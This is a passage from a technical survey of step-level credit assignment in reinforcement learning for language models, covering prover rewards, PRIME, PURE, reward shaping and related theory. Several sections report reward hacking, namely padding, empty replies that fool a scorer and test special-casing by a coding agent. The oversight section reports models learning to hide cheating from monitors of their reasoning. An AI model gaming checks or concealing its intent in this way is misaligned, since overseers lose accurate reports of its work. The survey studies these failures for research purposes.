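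where $Q^\pi$ is the expected outcome reward after the span, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance of success and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

The prover $\mu$ has to differ from the model $\pi$. If $\mu = \pi$, the second term only repeats information already in the first, and the expected update points in the same direction as it would in outcome training. Span advantages estimated from the model's own continuations therefore only reduce noise in that update. Changing its direction requires measuring progress under another model.

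A good prover succeeds more often after good steps than after bad ones. If a prover makes $K$ attempts with the model and keeps a correct one if any exists, it succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - Q)^K$, where $Q$ is the model's chance of success on a single attempt. A step that raises $Q$ from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore raises the prover's chance from $1 - 0.95^K$ to $1 - 0.90^K$.

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
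|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | +0.16 |
| 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | +0.04 |

Given 64 attempts, the prover nearly always succeeds with or without the step. The best prover can therefore be weaker than the model it helps to train. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. Progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples.

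The gain depends on crediting each step with only its own progress. From any step to the end, the prover's progress rewards add up to $R - V^\mu(S_k)$. The second term is only a baseline, so crediting a step with all progress from that point on would amount to outcome training. However, using only the step's own progress risks reinforcing a step that helps the prover but hurts the model. According to the theory of Setlur and colleagues, a prover should therefore distinguish the model's steps well without disagreeing too much with the model about which are better.

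### Step rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui and colleagues, 2025), gets step rewards without any step labels. It trains a second language model $\pi_\phi$ on outcomes, so that correct responses become more likely under it than under a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and incorrect ones less likely. The reward for a span is

$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(z_k \mid S_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_k \mid S_k)},$$

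where $\beta$ sets the scale. Summing over the spans gives the learned score $r(y)$ of the whole response. The sum up to any boundary is also a kind of value:

$$r_1 + \dots + r_k = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid S_{k+1}\big].$$

The right-hand side averages the scores of the reference model's continuations, giving higher scores more weight. Each PRIME reward is therefore a change in value, like a span advantage, but it is computed from the reference model's continuations and a learned score instead of the real outcome. PRIME keeps training $\pi_\phi$ on new responses as the main model changes, and adds the real outcome reward to the step rewards.

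Comparisons with PRIME are hard to interpret because the competing models used different training data. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that a published PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, and a model they trained only on final answers averaged 48.3%.

### Checking each span directly

Some responses divide into parts that a program can check separately. A model might describe seven pictures in turn or answer four questions about a set of charts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*, compare each part with its own reference text or answer. If $r_{i,k}$ is the score of part $k$ in response $i$, its advantage is

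$$\hat A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}{\text{std}(r_{1,k}, \dots, r_{G,k})}.$$

This method applies GRPO to each part separately. It measures each part's quality instead of estimating that part's effect on the final result, so it needs no critic or continuations.

The reduction in noise is easy to calculate when the parts are independent. Kim and colleagues show that the average squared difference between whole-response credit and a part's own credit is $2(1-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the correlation between them. With four independent, equally variable parts, the correlation between their mean score and any one score is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, so the average squared difference is 1.0, which equals the variance of the part's own credit. With seven parts, it is about 1.24.

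The method beat GRPO by 1.2 to 2.8 points on a text-similarity score for picture descriptions. On chart questions, it raised the accuracy of models that reasoned before answering by 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. For captions of related scientific figures, an equal mix of part-level and whole-response credit worked better than either alone. Parts of a mathematical solution depend on each other even more strongly. A correct early step may not help reach the answer, so checking steps separately can't replace span advantages in mathematics.

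### How models game summed step rewards

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes the sum of all rewards, so a model that gets a positive reward for every correct step can raise its total by writing more of them. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports models adding correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models repeating early steps that earn partial credit. It applies a 0.3 penalty when a scorer finds such loops in a response without the exact answer.

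Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recount an older case. A simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for riding towards its goal, with no penalty for riding away, learned to ride in circles. They proposed bonuses of the form

$$F_k = \gamma \Phi(S_{k+1}) - \Phi(S_k),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. This technique is called potential-based shaping. Moving away now costs as much as moving back earns. With no discount, and a potential of zero for a finished response, the bonuses telescope and the total reward is

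$$R + \sum_k F_k = R - \Phi(x).$$

The prompt is fixed, so the bonuses can't change which response scores best.

Suppose a scorer gives 0.2 for every correct step and the checker adds 1 for a correct answer. The last column uses shaping instead, with a potential of 0.50 at the prompt.

| Response | Summed step rewards plus outcome | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|
| Five correct steps, correct answer | 2.0 | +0.50 |
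| The same solution with ten useless lines added | 4.0 | +0.50 |
| 25 useless but true lines, wrong answer | 5.0 | −0.50 |

With summed rewards, the worst response gets the highest total. Scoring each step by its value has the same flaw, because each useless line written when the value is 0.90 adds another 0.90 to the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that when the advantage function of any policy is used as the reward, maximizing its sum also maximizes the original reward. They also construct a problem in which summing the values leads to a policy that falls at least 1/3 short of the best one.

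Span advantages are potential-based rewards with the estimated value as the potential, so padding can't inflate their total, but individual spans can still get too much credit. If a critic wrongly raises its prediction by 0.03 after every useless line, ten such lines receive +0.30 in total, and the final span loses the same amount when the real outcome arrives. If the algorithm credits each span with only its own change ($\lambda = 0$), training still makes the useless lines more likely. At $\lambda = 1$, each line's credit includes the later loss, so the error cancels. Credits from sampled continuations avoid the problem because their errors are random.

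*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) applies a similar idea to process reward models. Its Delta mechanism uses the differences between the scores of adjacent steps, so the total reward stays bounded no matter how many steps the model writes. Its Clip mechanism caps the reward for each step.

### PURE: only the worst step counts

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, on the reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Take four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7:

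| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The sum gives even the wrong third step a positive total. Adding ten harmless steps at the start, each scored 0.9, would raise the first total to 10.8 but leave the minimum at −0.6. PURE loses some precision in return, since it also penalizes steps 1 and 2 for a mistake that came after them.

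Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates because the model learned to write plans without solving anything. With the minimum rule and no answer checks, the model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, up from 39.5% before training and close to the 48.3% it reached with final-answer rewards. It also reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the steps.

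The minimum rule instead encourages fewer steps, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Around training step 270, the model began to give empty replies or ones such as "Thank you", which the scorer rated highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high ratings to the scorer reading from left to right, so it can't account for the lack of a solution afterward.

Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the lead over final-answer rewards came from one 40-question test, but two other models also improved, by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

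### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without process reward models

DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, whether a step is correct is hard to determine, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but considered their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

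Later work weakens the first objection most. Span advantages don't require meaningful steps, and PRIME can assign rewards token by token.

The second objection remains strong outside structured tasks. Of the 42 credit-assignment papers in Zhang's audit, 32 propose a response to the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. One solution is to write deterministic checks where the task allows them. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained with such checks averaged 60.8% on judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, compared with 57.7% for GRPO with outcome rewards. They couldn't apply this approach to general medical questions, which have no checkable steps.

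Reward hacking has become more manageable but hasn't gone away. G3PO ranks the responses in a group by correctness first and uses the process reward model only to order responses with the same result, so a wrong answer can never outrank a correct one. Pronesti and colleagues compared this with adding the two rewards, and continued both runs for three times the usual length.

| Method | Training length | Accuracy (%) | Process reward | Tokens per response |
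|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added rewards | Standard | 76.4 | 0.65 | 410 |
| Added rewards | Three times | 74.8 | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Standard | 78.1 | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Three times | 77.6 | 0.77 | 740 |

Both models learned to raise their scores by writing more, but G3PO lost less accuracy. The mathematics results come from one training run per method.

PRIME avoids part of the retraining problem because it updates its scorer with outcome labels that the main training already collects. But none of these studies tests DeepSeek's conclusion at R1's scale. They trained models with at most 9 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion.

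### Is learning from outcomes statistically harder?

A single outcome seems to contain much less information than a reward for every step. Jia and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the difference in the data needed is modest. Their method takes $n$ recorded runs with only a total reward each and fits a reward function for single steps whose sums match those totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated performance of any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

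$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C$ measures coverage. For each state-action pair, divide how often $\pi$ visits it by how often the policy that produced the data does; $C$ is the largest of these ratios. The amount of data required therefore grows only polynomially with the number of steps, as it does with step rewards.

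The theorem assumes that the runs are independent samples from one fixed policy, that the total is a sum of step rewards, and that the candidate reward functions include the true one. It is useful only if $C$ is small, which is the main difficulty for text. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks between two options at random in each of 20 steps, and the best policy always picks the first. $C$ is 2 if the state records only the step number, but $2^{20}$, or about a million, if the state is the whole prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states reduces to coverage of whole responses in this setting. Guarantees for step rewards also depend on $C$, so when $C$ is this large the theory gives no useful bound for either kind of supervision.

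Ren and Xie (2026) calculate the difference more exactly in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs when learning from total rewards, while the known lower bound with step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ comes from seeing only the sum of the rewards.

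Outcome labels can require far more data when the outcome isn't a sum. Ren and Xie prove that if a run succeeds only when every step does, the required data can grow as $2^H$, even when $C$ is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,000 runs to get within 1/8 of the best policy, because almost every run fails and the failures all look alike. A model that already solves half of its training problems is far from this situation, but one that almost never succeeds could learn much faster from step labels.

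Those two results concern fixed datasets. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that collects its own data, which is closer to how developers train language models. They also find that outcome feedback needs a polynomial number of samples under good coverage, but they describe a two-step problem where it needs exponentially more samples than step rewards as the number of reward parameters grows.

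All three papers treat step rewards as hidden parts of the quantity training should maximize. Human step labels can also reflect requirements that the final check ignores, such as sound reasoning, and no amount of outcome data would reveal these requirements.

### Oversight of the reasoning

A person or a reliable scorer can reject a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, but credit derived from a final check measures only how each span affects the result of that check. Suppose a coding agent has a 0.40 chance of passing its tests and then writes a special case that returns the expected outputs. Its chance rises to 1.00, so the span containing the special case gets an advantage of +0.60. Outcome training also rewards this trick, along with everything else in the response. The agent could learn the trick faster with span credit, because span credit removes noise.

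Process reward models aren't yet dependable enough to prevent this on their own. The one that Cheng and colleagues trained scored 57.5 out of 100, the best published result at the time, on a test that balances finding the first error against accepting error-free solutions. In one of their runs, the answer checker began to accept long, highly repetitive responses that happened to contain the correct answer. The process reward model didn't detect the pattern either, and training collapsed within five updates.

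Penalizing written reasoning may also teach a model to stop writing down what it does. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that penalized a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks. With heavy training, the model learned to hide its intent while it went on cheating. The paper recommends against putting strong optimization pressure on written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (Google, October 2026) reports a similar effect after a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The danger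 applies to process supervision that punishes suspicious statements. It is less clear that it applies to labels that only mark errors in arithmetic or logic.

A search found no study that tests whether outcome-derived span credit has the same effect. In principle, the answer depends on what the final checker reads. If it runs only the finished program, a sentence such as "I'll special-case the tests" doesn't lower the chance of success, and may get positive credit because it leads to the cheat. If the checker also reads the reasoning and fails responses that contain such admissions, the estimated chance of success drops at that sentence. Span credit would then penalize that exact sentence, which could teach the model to conceal cheating faster than whole-response credit does. Developers could test this by training models with each kind of credit on tasks with known shortcuts, then comparing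 how often each model takes the shortcuts and how often it mentions them.

### Comparing the methods

No study has compared all of these methods directly, so the suitable tasks in the table are based on what each method needs and where it can fail.

| Method | Label cost | Extra computation | Main bias | How a model can game it | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Very high | A scorer reads each response | Scorer errors on new kinds of text | Padding if scores are summed, very short responses under a minimum rule | Proofs and other work where the reasoning must be sound |
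| Step scores from sampled values | Final answers | Many continuations to train the scorer, then little | Recoverable mistakes get high scores | Padding if scores are summed | Ranking finished solutions |
| Progress under a prover | Final answers | Continuations from the prover, then a scorer | The prover may benefit from different steps | Text that helps the prover or fools the scorer | Hard problems that the model rarely solves |
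| PRIME | Final answers | A second model, trained throughout | Errors in a score learned from outcomes | Text that raises the learned score | Mathematics and code with reliable checks |
| SD-GRPO | A reference for each part | Very little | Ignores effects on other parts | Weaknesses in the part-level check | Descriptions and sets of separate questions |
| Span advantages from continuations | Final answers | Many continuations throughout training | Little, if boundaries depend only on earlier text | Weaknesses in the final check | Short reasoning and environments that can be restored |
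| Span advantages from a critic | Final answers or preferences | A critic, trained throughout | Critic errors, especially at low $\lambda$ | Weaknesses in the final check, and text the critic overrates | Long reasoning and tool use |
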